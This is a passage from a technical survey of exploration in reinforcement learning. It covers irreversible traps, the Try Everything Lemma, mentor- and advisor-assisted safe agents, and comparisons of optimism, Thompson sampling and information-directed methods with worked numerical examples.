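Most regret guarantees exclude this problem by assumption. UCRL2 assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, and episodic algorithms return it to a starting state. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that bandit algorithms need only a weaker condition. If the average reward of every action is bounded, a single try can lose only a limited amount of reward. For general environments, Sunehag and Hutter mention the condition that the best achievable value is the same after every history that can occur. Under this condition, the agent's earlier actions cannot have reduced the value it can still get by acting optimally.

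Some definitions of regret hide the assumption that mistakes can be undone. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a measure that compares the agent in each episode with one that has the same past but acts optimally from then on. By this measure, an agent that enters a trap in the third episode does badly in that episode and perfectly in every later one, because the agent it is compared with is then in the trap too. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense, over broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

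Real resets limit the damage to one episode at a time, but the agent still loses reward in each damaged episode. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives a lower bound on this loss for a learner that doesn't know which actions are valid, where an invalid action ends all reward until the next episode. In its example, only one of 20 possible first actions is valid, and any learner's expected loss in the worst case is at least five full episodes of reward.

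### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, without the assumption, learning to behave optimally everywhere is itself dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value achievable from its current situation. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually causes any event that remains within its reach. It will therefore destroy itself unless its destruction becomes permanently inaccessible, in which case they call it incapacitated.

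The proof relies on the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose an agent with this guarantee presses a certain button six times and never again, although it keeps having the chance. Now imagine a second environment that matches the true one until the seventh press, which brings the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee covers it. But the agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it never makes the seventh press in the second one either. It keeps earning less than the maximum even though the maximum is always one press away, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often.

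If each press has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, the agent survives 1,000 presses with probability 0.37 and 10,000 presses with probability 0.00005. If it keeps pressing forever, its chance of survival is zero. The lemma also covers longer plans, such as walking to a cliff and jumping. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

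No number of failures can rule out the imagined heaven, as with the unreachable state in Ortner's example. But Ortner's agent loses only a little reward at each step, while this agent eventually loses everything.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum. An agent already in heaven would have no reason to press the button. The restriction is mild, and Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would try everything even without this assumption.

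A more demanding condition is that the agent must have infinitely many recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed probability of being fatal if taken. If the risk instead falls quickly enough, the agent may press forever and survive. For example, if the first press is fatal with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on, the agent survives all of them with probability 1/2.

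"Incapacitated" is also a strong word for what the theorem establishes. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world could be unable to destroy itself only if it had lost most of its abilities, and they compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who is not allowed a pen. But an agent could also be unable to destroy itself because someone had filled in the only pit in the area, and it would lose little as a result. The theorem doesn't distinguish these cases. It also gives no time limit, so an agent might work usefully for a very long time before its fatal experiment.

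The most important assumption for optimistic agents is that the guarantee covers every computable environment. Sunehag and Hutter's basic agent considers only finitely many hypotheses, so it runs out of tests. This limits how many risks it takes, but each one can still be fatal, and two hypotheses are enough for that in the heaven-and-hell example. Their agent with a growing class of hypotheses has no such limit. If its list includes the hypotheses that heaven comes at the seventh press, at the eighth and so on, it will keep returning to the button.

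An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to it always giving 0. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent should try the second action at the start, because trying it once and then taking the better option is worth 5.875, compared with 5 for never trying. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward of 1 falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 4.55, which is less than 5, so the agent never tries it again. It may be missing a reward of 1 per step, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

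### Ruling out disasters first

Sunehag and Hutter briefly suggest combining pessimism and optimism. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster under at least one hypothesis in its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the example of the button that changes the reward to 0.6 or 0, this agent does not press the button.

The drawback is that one mistaken hypothesis of harm can rule out the best action forever. If the button would have raised the reward to 0.6, the agent loses 0.1 at every step and never sees evidence against the hypothesis that kept it from pressing. Optimism was meant to prevent this kind of uncontradicted pessimism. Sunehag and Hutter point out that their error bounds still apply, but only to the environments that remain once the forbidden actions are removed, and these may offer much less reward.

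The filter also becomes stricter as the hypothesis class grows. A class of all computable environments contains, for every action, a hypothesis under which that action is disastrous, so the filter would reject every action. In the heaven-and-hell example, it removes both actions, and Sunehag and Hutter say the agent would then have to consider both again. The method therefore needs a designer to have already excluded the hypotheses that wrongly predict disaster, which amounts to knowing in advance which actions are safe.

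### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic counterpart to Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent. The pessimistic agent takes its most probable hypotheses until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the plan with the best worst case among them. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to the button being good. With β = 0.8, it considers only the good hypothesis and presses. With β = 0.95, it must also consider the bad one, under which pressing is worth 0, so it doesn't press.

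Such an agent would learn little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were true. It asks the mentor to act if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

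In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help shrinks to zero. It can outperform, for example, a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, because it learns to choose the higher reward more than half the time.

The safety result is that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event, even one its designers didn't think of or couldn't define. The proof uses a hypothesis that matches the true environment until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, no observation can distinguish this hypothesis from the truth. If β is high enough to keep the hypothesis under consideration, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The Try Everything Lemma used the same construction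 with a heaven in place of the zero reward, which led the agent to try everything.

The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the initial weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the warning hypothesis relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a risk of at most 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999. The class must also contain the warning hypothesis.

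This protection has serious drawbacks. The agent avoids unprecedented benefits as well as unprecedented disasters, and it has no protection against a disaster the mentor causes. Its performance guarantee holds only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of hypotheses.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested a less cautious design, Mentee, which maximises its expected reward but leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid, each cell had a one in five chance of containing a trap that would give the agent a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It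 asked for help on about 7 per cent of steps. This result depended on the mentor knowing where the traps were, and Mentee is not guaranteed to avoid traps when it acts on its own beliefs.

### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption about its helper, the advisor, and gets a stronger guarantee. It assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state the advisor takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour.

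At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act and learns from what the advisor does. In the heaven-and-hell example, the agent needs to do this only once, because the advisor takes only the action that leads to heaven.

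The agent's regret is measured against the best policy from the beginning, so a trap counts in full. As the agent becomes more patient, its regret as a share of the greatest possible value shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of requests grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Unlike the pessimist, it approaches the best possible performance even if the advisor is mediocre. However, the bound is loose. It includes a factor of N^(3/2) for N hypotheses, so with ten hypotheses it is uninformative until 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about a million, even without the other factors. Kosoy's proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

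In the real world, an agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states by assuming that the mentor's advice for one state is nearly as good in similar ones. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually apply to a 3.1 mm spot. The agent asks for help when no earlier case with the same proposed action is similar enough, and otherwise acts by itself.

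Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but then acts separately. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the regret grows at every step. They prove that both the regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than time, roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) when n numbers describe each state. For a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 if n is 1 and 534,000 if n is 10, ignoring other factors. The result guarantees only the mentor's level of performance, and it requires the agent to be able to measure how similar two states are. They compare this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

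### A safe fallback instead of a mentor

Some agents have no one to ask but have an action or policy they know to be safe. Many safe exploration methods rely on that action or policy and treat reward and danger separately. The agent must keep a cost, such as the risk of a collision, below a limit. When planning, it assumes the highest rewards consistent with its data, which encourages it to explore, but also the highest costs, which makes it cautious.

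Suppose the average cost per step must not exceed 0.5, the fallback costs 0.2, and an untried policy might cost anything up to 1. If the agent uses the new policy 37.5 per cent of the time and the fallback otherwise, it stays within the limit even in the worst case. If early results show that the new policy costs at most 0.6, the agent can use it 75 per cent of the time, and once results show that it costs less than 0.5, the agent can use it all the time. With a fallback that costs 0.45, the agent could use the new policy only about 9 per cent of the time at first, so it would learn more slowly.

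Liaw and Plaut explain that such guarantees generally require the agent to know how far its fallback stays below the limit, and the possible violation at any step to be bounded. The second requirement excludes the worst traps, such as an action that ends everything. An agent that takes such an action 9 per cent of the time will not survive long.

Cohen and colleagues also list methods that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return. These methods keep the agent out of hell, but also out of heaven, because it can't return from either.

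Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm allows for unlimited losses. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains or follows an existing policy. Abstaining earns a reward of 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 and possibly far less than 0. The policy is known to do well in one familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

The agent abstains when the situation is too unfamiliar, that is, outside a trusted region. Inside the region, it groups similar situations and acts unless the data show that acting in that group does harm. It is therefore optimistic inside the region, much like UCB1, and pessimistic outside it. The region's radius is the logarithm of the number of rounds, about 14 for a million rounds. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single mistake inside the region lowers the reward by at most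 about 14.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time, because the agent has nowhere safe to learn.

Their algorithm does achieve such regret when the distribution of situations is fixed, but slowly. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per round. Even when one number describes each situation, the algorithm's bound, ignoring constants, is better than this only in runs of more than about 20 million rounds. Their model also has no permanent traps like hell, where an agent keeps losing. Any single loss in their model, however large, becomes negligible in a long enough run.

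## How does optimism compare with other ways of exploring?

An optimistic agent tests a hypothesis by taking the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true. It therefore finds underrated options quickly and never spends a step on an option that cannot be the best. But it skips actions that earn nothing themselves, even when one of them would show whether the hypothesis is true with less total loss of reward.

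Two small problems show how other schemes differ from optimism. In the problem of the underrated option, the agent knows that option A gives a reward of 0.5 and option B gives 0.2. It assigns probability 0.05 to the truth, under which C gives 0.8, and 0.95 to Hypothesis 3, under which C gives 0.1. Trying C once reveals which is correct. In the problem of the labelled buttons, one of 1,000 equally likely buttons gives a reward of 1 at every press, and the others give nothing. The agent can also spend a step reading a label, which earns no reward but identifies the winning button.

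| Scheme | How it chooses an action | Step at which it first tries C | Reward lost with the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Best plan under the most favourable hypothesis | 1 | about 500 |
| Random exploration | What looks best, or a random action on one step in ten | 30 | about 500, then 0.1 per step |
| Exploration by information (Inq) | What looks best, or an informative action if there is much to learn | 5 or sooner | about 2 |
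| Full Bayesian planning | Best plan on average, counting what it may learn | never | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | Best plan under one randomly drawn hypothesis | 20 | about 500 |
| Information-directed sampling | Lowest ratio of squared expected loss to information | 24 | 1 |

These are averages, with a discount factor of 0.9 for the Bayesian planner.

### Random actions and exploration phases

An epsilon-greedy agent takes the action that looks best, except on a fixed share of steps, when it picks an action at random. It discovers an error only if a random action exposes it. It also never stops exploring. With options A, B and C, a random choice earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.8, so an agent that picks at random on one step in ten keeps losing an average of 0.03 per step after it has learned everything. A designer can avoid this by making the random actions rarer over time. Cohen, Catt and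 Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that simple schemes of this kind are enough for an agent to behave optimally in the long run if the environment is an MDP.

Exploring at random can take far longer than exploring optimistically. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, use a chain of N states in which the agent earns a reward only if it goes right at every one of N steps. An agent that moves at random until it first sees the reward needs about 2ᴺ episodes, which is about a million for N = 20 and 10¹⁵ for N = 50. An optimistic agent heads for the states it has not yet seen, so its learning time grows only as a power of N.

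Other algorithms choose explicitly between earning reward and exploring. E³ ("explicit explore or exploit"), which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, labels states as known or unknown, as R-MAX does. In a known state, it calculates whether it can earn a nearly optimal reward without leaving the known states. If it can, it does so. Otherwise, it heads for an unknown state. It needs a polynomial number of steps to do nearly as well as possible.

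MERL and BayesExp use exploration phases in general environments. MERL tests policies to which its hypotheses assign different values. BayesExp is a Bayesian agent that explores when it expects to learn enough. It can work with infinitely many hypotheses at once, and its average shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment. Despite these agents' good guarantees, Sunehag and Hutter argue that both behave irrationally while exploring.

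### Is optimism rational?

Suppose a poor option is worth between 0 and 0.3, and a good option between 0.7 and 0.8. The good option is better wherever the true values fall in these ranges. An algorithm that explores whatever is most uncertain still tests the poor option, because its range is three times as wide. An optimistic agent takes the good option. Sunehag and Hutter write that optimists investigate whether a policy is as good as it might be, but not "whether something is bad or very bad".

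If there is also a risky option worth between 0.2 and 0.85, the optimist takes it, because 0.85 is the highest possible value of any option. But if every value in each range is equally likely, the risky option is worth 0.525 on average and the good one 0.75. The optimist has therefore made a mistake by the usual standard of rational choice, which is to maximise expected reward.

Sunehag and Hutter defend optimistic agents by weakening the standard. They describe a choice as a bet, a list of what the agent gains or loses under each possible outcome. The opposite bet swaps the gains and losses.

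| | Strict axioms | Weaker axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Any bet | The agent accepts it, rejects it, or is willing to do either | The agent accepts it or rejects it, never both |
| Opposite bets | It accepts one exactly when it rejects the other | If it rejects one, it accepts the other, but it may accept both |
| Combined bets | If it accepts two bets, it accepts them in any positive amounts together | If it rejects two bets, it rejects them in any positive amounts together |
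| Certain results | It accepts a certain profit | It rejects a certain loss |

An agent that obeys the strict axioms is a Bayesian, meaning that it behaves as if it had given each outcome one probability and accepted the bets with a positive expected gain. An agent that obeys the weaker axioms behaves as if it had a set of probability assignments, or priors, and accepted any bet with a positive expected gain under at least one of them. When it has to choose between several options, it rates each by the prior that gives that option the highest expected reward, then takes the option with the highest rating.

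Swapping acceptance and rejection in the weaker axioms produces a pessimist, who accepts a bet only if it is acceptable under every prior. Economists usually use sets of priors in this cautious way. Sunehag and Hutter explain that someone who only predicts can be cautious, but an agent that has to generate its own experience must take some risks to learn.

A Bayesian can object that the optimist may accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose the optimist's two priors put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 1 on heads and loses 1.2 on tails, for an expected gain of 0.12 under the second prior. The mirror-image bet on tails has the same expected gain under the first. The optimist accepts either bet, but holding both loses 0.2 however the coin lands.

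Sunehag and Hutter answer the objection by pointing out that the agent never takes both bets at once, but an opponent who offered them in turn, on separate tosses of a fair coin, would still win 0.1 per toss on average. The agent stops losing only if it also considers the correct probability of 0.5 and discards the others as evidence accumulates. With a likelihood threshold of 0.01, this takes a couple of hundred tosses, during which the agent loses about 20.

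The risky option illustrates their other reply, that the agent may have to accept a bet to learn from it. Suppose the good option always gives 0.75 and a single try reveals the fixed value of the risky one. The risky option has a 15 per cent chance of being better. Trying it lowers the reward for that step by 0.225 on average, but raises the expected reward of every later step by about 0.008. A Bayesian agent that looks far enough ahead therefore also takes the risky option if its discount factor is above about 0.967.

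The optimist makes the same choice without looking ahead, which is why Sunehag and Hutter recommend the strict axioms for agents that can plan their whole lives and the weaker ones for agents that cannot. But the optimist is less selective about what it tries. If the risky option could be worth at most 0.76, a Bayesian would try it only if its discount factor were above 0.9996, while the optimist would try it even with a lower one.

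### Exploring to gain information

Cohen and colleagues designed the agent Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, to explore in proportion to how much it expects to learn. It measures learning by how far new observations move its probabilities. For every length m, it computes an expedition, the m-step plan it expects to move them furthest. At each step, it follows an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)), and otherwise does what looks best. The cap is 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two-step ones and 1/36 for three-step ones.

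Inq decides again at each step whether to continue. If it continues with a probability of at most 1/36 each time, it completes a given three-step expedition at most about once in 47,000 opportunities. An agent that committed to every long expedition would repeatedly lower its own value, which is a reason to accept this apparent waste.

In the problem of the underrated option, one try of C yields about 0.2 nats of information, so with a proportionality constant of 1, Inq tries C with probability at least 0.2 per step. The Bayesian planner never tries it. Inq would still try C if the result could not affect its choice, for example if the two hypotheses put C at 0.1 and 0.2.

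Cohen and colleagues prove that the value of Inq's behaviour approaches the best achievable value with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided its effective horizon does not keep growing. No earlier agent had this guarantee, and Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no agent without randomness could have it. A randomising agent can, for example, explore with probability 1/t at step t, so that it explores only about 14 times in the first million steps but never stops exploring.

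Unlike the optimistic proof, this one uses a limit on how much the agent can learn. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in its lifetime. The information it expects from each expedition therefore shrinks to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Eventually Inq has little left to learn about any plan of a given length, including plans it hardly ever follows. Its off-path predictions become nearly right, whereas an optimistic agent's may stay wrong forever.

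Inq faces the dangers of an agent that tries everything, and no computer could run the version that considers all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Inq in grids containing one cell that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered it. They averaged results over 50 runs for each agent, and every agent planned six steps ahead. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. According to Cohen and colleagues, this was because the Thompson-sampling agent often drew a hypothesis in which the reward lay more than six steps away, and then wandered at random because it could not plan that far ahead.

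A full Bayesian planner includes the benefit of anything it may learn in the expected reward of each plan, so it needs no separate incentive to explore. With the labelled buttons and a discount factor of 0.9, it calculates that reading the label is worth 9, while pressing a button first and reading the label after a failure is worth about 8.1. By definition, no agent does better on average if the true environment is drawn from the planner's prior. In a particular environment, however, the planner may get stuck, as it does with the underrated option.

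Such planning is also infeasible for all but the smallest problems, because the planner has to consider every possible sequence of observations and what it would believe after each one. A common shortcut is to average the models under the current beliefs and plan as if this average were known to be correct and the planner would learn nothing more. This takes much less computation, but it removes the planner's only reason to explore.

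At each step, information-directed sampling chooses the action, or random mix of actions, with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to the information the agent expects to gain about which action is best. Reading the label loses 1 and yields 6.9 nats, for a ratio of 0.14. Pressing one of the 1,000 buttons loses almost as much but yields only 0.008 nats, for a ratio of about 126. In the example with the underrated option, A loses little but reveals nothing, and C loses 0.38 on average, so the agent tries C on about 4 per cent of steps.

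### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities. It follows the best plan under that hypothesis for an episode, updates its probabilities and draws again. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) applies the method to MDPs and traces the idea to 1933. The agent escapes a wrong hypothesis when it eventually draws another whose plan leads somewhere new. In the problem of the underrated option, it draws the true hypothesis one time in 20.

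The method works for nearly the same reason as optimism. Let ν be the hypothesis in use, π the best policy under it and μ the true environment. Since V*(ν) equals V(π, ν), the agent's loss is

V*(μ) − V(π, μ) = [V*(μ) − V*(ν)] + [V(π, ν) − V(π, μ)].

The left bracket compares the best achievable values, and optimism ensures that it is never positive. Thompson sampling ensures only that it averages zero, provided that the prior is right, because the agent then draws each hypothesis with the probability that it is true given the data. Either way, the right bracket remains, which is the error in the hypothesis's prediction about the agent's own policy, and experience corrects that error.

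Osband and Van Roy conclude that, averaged over the prior, Thompson sampling's regret bound is at most about twice that of any optimistic algorithm whose proof has this form. This includes algorithms that nobody has invented yet or that would take too long to compute. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) made the same connection earlier for bandits, and described the benefit as keeping the guarantees "without requiring explicit, designed, optimism".

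Thompson sampling can perform well on average over the prior and still perform badly in particular environments. In *Regret Bounds for Linear Bandit Algs* (2021), Hamidi reports a proof that its worst-case regret in linear bandits can grow in proportion to time. The usual remedy is to sample from a wider distribution than the data justify. According to *Geometry-Aware Bandit Algorithms*, this widening is necessary, and the resulting worst-case bound is still weaker than the bound for the optimistic algorithm OFUL. The known bounds differ by a factor of the square root of the number of features, which is four for 16 features. In general environments, Thompson sampling's average shortfall goes to zero, but Cohen and colleagues note that its value does not approach the best value with probability 1, whereas Inq's does.

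### Confidence sets that are jointly too generous

Thompson sampling often learns much faster than UCRL2 in simulations, despite its weaker worst-case guarantee. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, show this for a version of RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer can drift downstream to a small reward or swim upstream to a large one. They attribute the difference to how optimistic algorithms add up their uncertainties.

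Suppose an action leads at random to one of 100 states, each with its own unknown average reward. After 1,000 tries, the agent has seen each state about ten times, so each estimate may be off by about 1/√10, or 0.32. An algorithm that sets every state to the top of its interval overestimates the action's value by 0.32. But some estimates will be too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, and the uncertainty about their average is only about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The algorithm exaggerates this uncertainty tenfold, and in general by the square root of the number of states. Geometrically, it treats the set of plausible models as a box and picks a corner, although the models consistent with the data form a rounder region that excludes the corners.

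The same thing happens over time. In an example from Osband and Van Roy, a safe action gives a total reward of 1. Another leads through a series of steps with uncertain rewards that average zero. Suppose there are 100 steps and each reward has a standard deviation of 0.01. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.1. An algorithm that adds two standard deviations at every step predicts a total of 2 and takes the uncertain action. A Thompson-sampling agent would take it with the probability that the total exceeds 1, which is about one in 10²³.

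Osband and Van Roy ran UCRL2 and Thompson sampling on their chain at lengths from 2 to 100, with ten runs per length and up to ten million episodes per run. They counted the episodes until the average loss per episode fell to 0.1. This learning time grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2 and as N³ for Thompson sampling, so going from 10 states to 50 multiplies it by about 3,000 for UCRL2 and 125 for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling learned the best policy in every run. This success went beyond the Bayesian guarantee, because the chains were hard cases not drawn from the agent's prior.

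Osband and Van Roy accept that an optimistic algorithm with tighter confidence sets could do as well, but argue that it would probably take too long to compute. In linear bandits with many options, finding the most favourable model in a tight confidence set can be NP-hard. But their prediction was too pessimistic for ordinary MDPs, where UCBVI comes close to the best worst-case rate and plans about as fast as if the MDP were known. It does this by giving each state-action pair one bonus for its combined uncertainty about what comes next. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against UCRL2's confidence sets than against optimism.

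### A poor option that is worth trying

With the labelled buttons, an optimistic agent never reads the label, however good its confidence set, because under every hypothesis some button gives a reward of 1 and reading the label gives nothing. Thompson sampling never reads it either, for the same reason. Sunehag and Hutter's example of an option worth at most 0.3 assumes that trying it reveals nothing about the other options. If it does reveal something about them, it can be worth trying even though its own reward is certain to be poor.

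In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) found a case of this kind in linear bandits with random rewards. Each option has two known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1 and 0, and the reward noise has variance 1.

| Option | Features | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Near-best | 0.99, 0.02 | 0.99 |

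Suppose the agent has learned from the best option that the first weight is 1, and call the other weight u. The near-best option gives an average reward of 0.99 + 0.02u, so it beats the best option only if u is above 0.5. To keep its regret low over n plays, the agent needs about ln n nats of evidence against u being above 0.5.

The agent can get this evidence from the poor option, whose average reward is u. Each play gives 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats, so the agent needs 8 ln n plays. Each play adds 1 to the regret, for a total of 8 ln n. In the near-best option, the same difference in u changes the average reward by only 0.01. Each play gives 0.01²/2 = 0.00005 nats, so the agent needs 20,000 ln n plays. Each adds only 0.01 to the regret, but the total is 200 ln n. Over a million plays, the regret is about 110 with the poor option and about 2,760 with the near-best one.

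An optimistic agent explores with the near-best option. It plays the poor one only while u might plausibly be 1 or more, which some early plays rule out. After that, it explores only with the near-best option, which might still be the best. Thompson sampling also stops playing the poor option, because it almost never draws a hypothesis under which that option is best. If the near-best option had the features 0.999 and 0.002, the loss from exploring with it would rise to 2,000 ln n, while the loss from using the poor option instead would stay at 8 ln n. Lattimore and Szepesvári conclude that no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling can reach the best possible long-run rate for such problems.

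The central argument for optimism still holds in this example. Until the agent's hypothesis is refuted, the agent loses at most 0.01 per play compared with the best option, and the loss per play shrinks as the hypothesis becomes less plausible. But when a better source of evidence is available, testing a plan by following it loses more reward than necessary.

The difference also takes a long time to appear. In the first 10,000 plays, the agent can lose at most 100 by playing the near-best option, but it loses about 74 by getting the evidence from the poor option. Algorithms designed for the best long-run rate often do worse early on. *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) reports that the existing ones had additional losses that dominated their regret "in all practically interesting regimes", and describes optimistic algorithms as practical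 though suboptimal in the long run.

Newer methods do better than optimism on this example. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) simulated it with near-best options at several distances from the best one. The paper's LinIMED algorithms had much lower regret than linear Thompson sampling and the optimistic algorithm LinUCB, and one of them matched information-directed sampling. LinIMED divides an option's squared estimated loss by a measure of the uncertainty about that option, which is a simpler version of the ratio in information-directed sampling.

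### Small-scale experiments

Reward-biased estimation, Kumar and Becker's method of adding a bonus for favourable models, has also done well against UCRL2 and Thompson sampling. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* compared the three on three MDPs, and the reward-biased method had the lowest regret in each. To make the comparison fair, all the algorithms were given the same random outcomes, generated in advance for each state-action pair. *The Reward Biased Method*, a later survey by Mete, Singh and Kumar, reports that the test problems included randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and 20 actions, and one with 50 states.

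Mete and colleagues attribute the result to how optimistic each method is. UCRL2 chooses the most favourable model in its confidence set, which lies on the edge of the set. The reward-biased method weighs predicted reward against fit to the data, so it usually chooses a model inside the set and closer to the truth. They suggest that UCB methods might improve if they were less optimistic. In simulated control of an unmanned aircraft, the reward-biased method beat an optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling, but it only marginally beat two methods that add random noise to the controls or the estimates.

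The proof does not cover the settings in these simulations. It shows that regret grows logarithmically if the weight on the bonus is large enough. With 20 states and 20 actions, the required weight is more than 80,000 times a logarithm, but the simulations used 10. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance which transitions are impossible. For MDPs, nobody has yet found an efficient way to compute the estimate.

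In 2025, Ma and Lee tested their algorithm EUBRL against a wider range of methods. The Chain task has five states, random transitions and a reward at the far end. The Loop task has two circuits of five steps each. One circuit gives a reward of 2 per lap and the other gives 1, so an agent can earn at most 400 in 1,000 steps. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 steps. Ma and Lee averaged their own results over 500 runs.

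| Method | Approach | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | Bonus for uncertainty, with less weight on uncertain reward estimates | 3,473 | 395 |
| MBIE-EB | Optimistic bonus | 3,462 | – |
| BEB | Bayesian model with a bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| Posterior sampling | One random model | 3,158 | 377 |
| R-MAX | Maximum reward for unknown actions | 3,090 | 394 |
| Mean model | Bayesian average without a bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
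| BOSS | Most favourable mixture of several random models | 3,003 | – |
| BEETLE | Approximation to full Bayesian planning | 1,754 | – |

On Chain, the three methods with bonuses beat posterior sampling by nearly 10 per cent. EUBRL's lead over MBIE-EB, an optimistic method from 2008, is smaller than its standard error of 16. The mean model earned 233 on Loop, close to the 200 an agent would earn by going round the worse circuit forever, which suggests that it often got stuck there.

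Ma and Lee also used DeepSea, a grid in which only one long sequence of moves leads to the reward, much like Osband and Van Roy's chain. In the version without randomness, most methods solved the task, but posterior sampling did badly as the grid grew. Ma and Lee suspect that it drew new models too often. Its poor performance is hard to reconcile with Osband and Van Roy's results, where posterior sampling solved every chain with up to 100 states. The two experiments used different priors for the rewards, which may explain some of the difference.

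EUBRL depends on its prior too. Ma and Lee prove that if the prior is wrong and so confident that the agent has little uncertainty to explore, EUBRL can keep choosing the worse arm of a two-armed bandit and make ε-errors indefinitely. A larger bonus guards against this but causes extra exploration when the prior is good.

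## Does the argument carry over to neural networks and language models?

The methods compared so far kept a separate record for each state and action, or an explicit list of hypotheses. Larger problems call for a neural network, a program that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce an estimate for any input, including inputs it was not trained on. The argument for optimism applies however the agent stores its estimates, provided that the predicted value of the agent's plan is at least as high as the best achievable value, and that experience corrects the prediction if the plan earns less. Ordinary neural network training does not guarantee either condition.

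### Where the proof breaks

The simplest way to make an agent optimistic is to start all its estimates at the highest possible reward, as R-MAX does. In a neural network, this optimism can disappear before the agent has tested it, because the network uses the same weights for many inputs.

Suppose a very small network estimates each option's reward by adding a number shared by all options to a number specific to that option. The shared number starts at 1, the highest possible reward, and the specific numbers start at 0. The true rewards are 0.5 for option A, 0.2 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate, and training then changes the network's numbers as little as possible to fit all the results so far.

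| Options tried | Estimate for A | Estimate for untried options |
|---|---|---|
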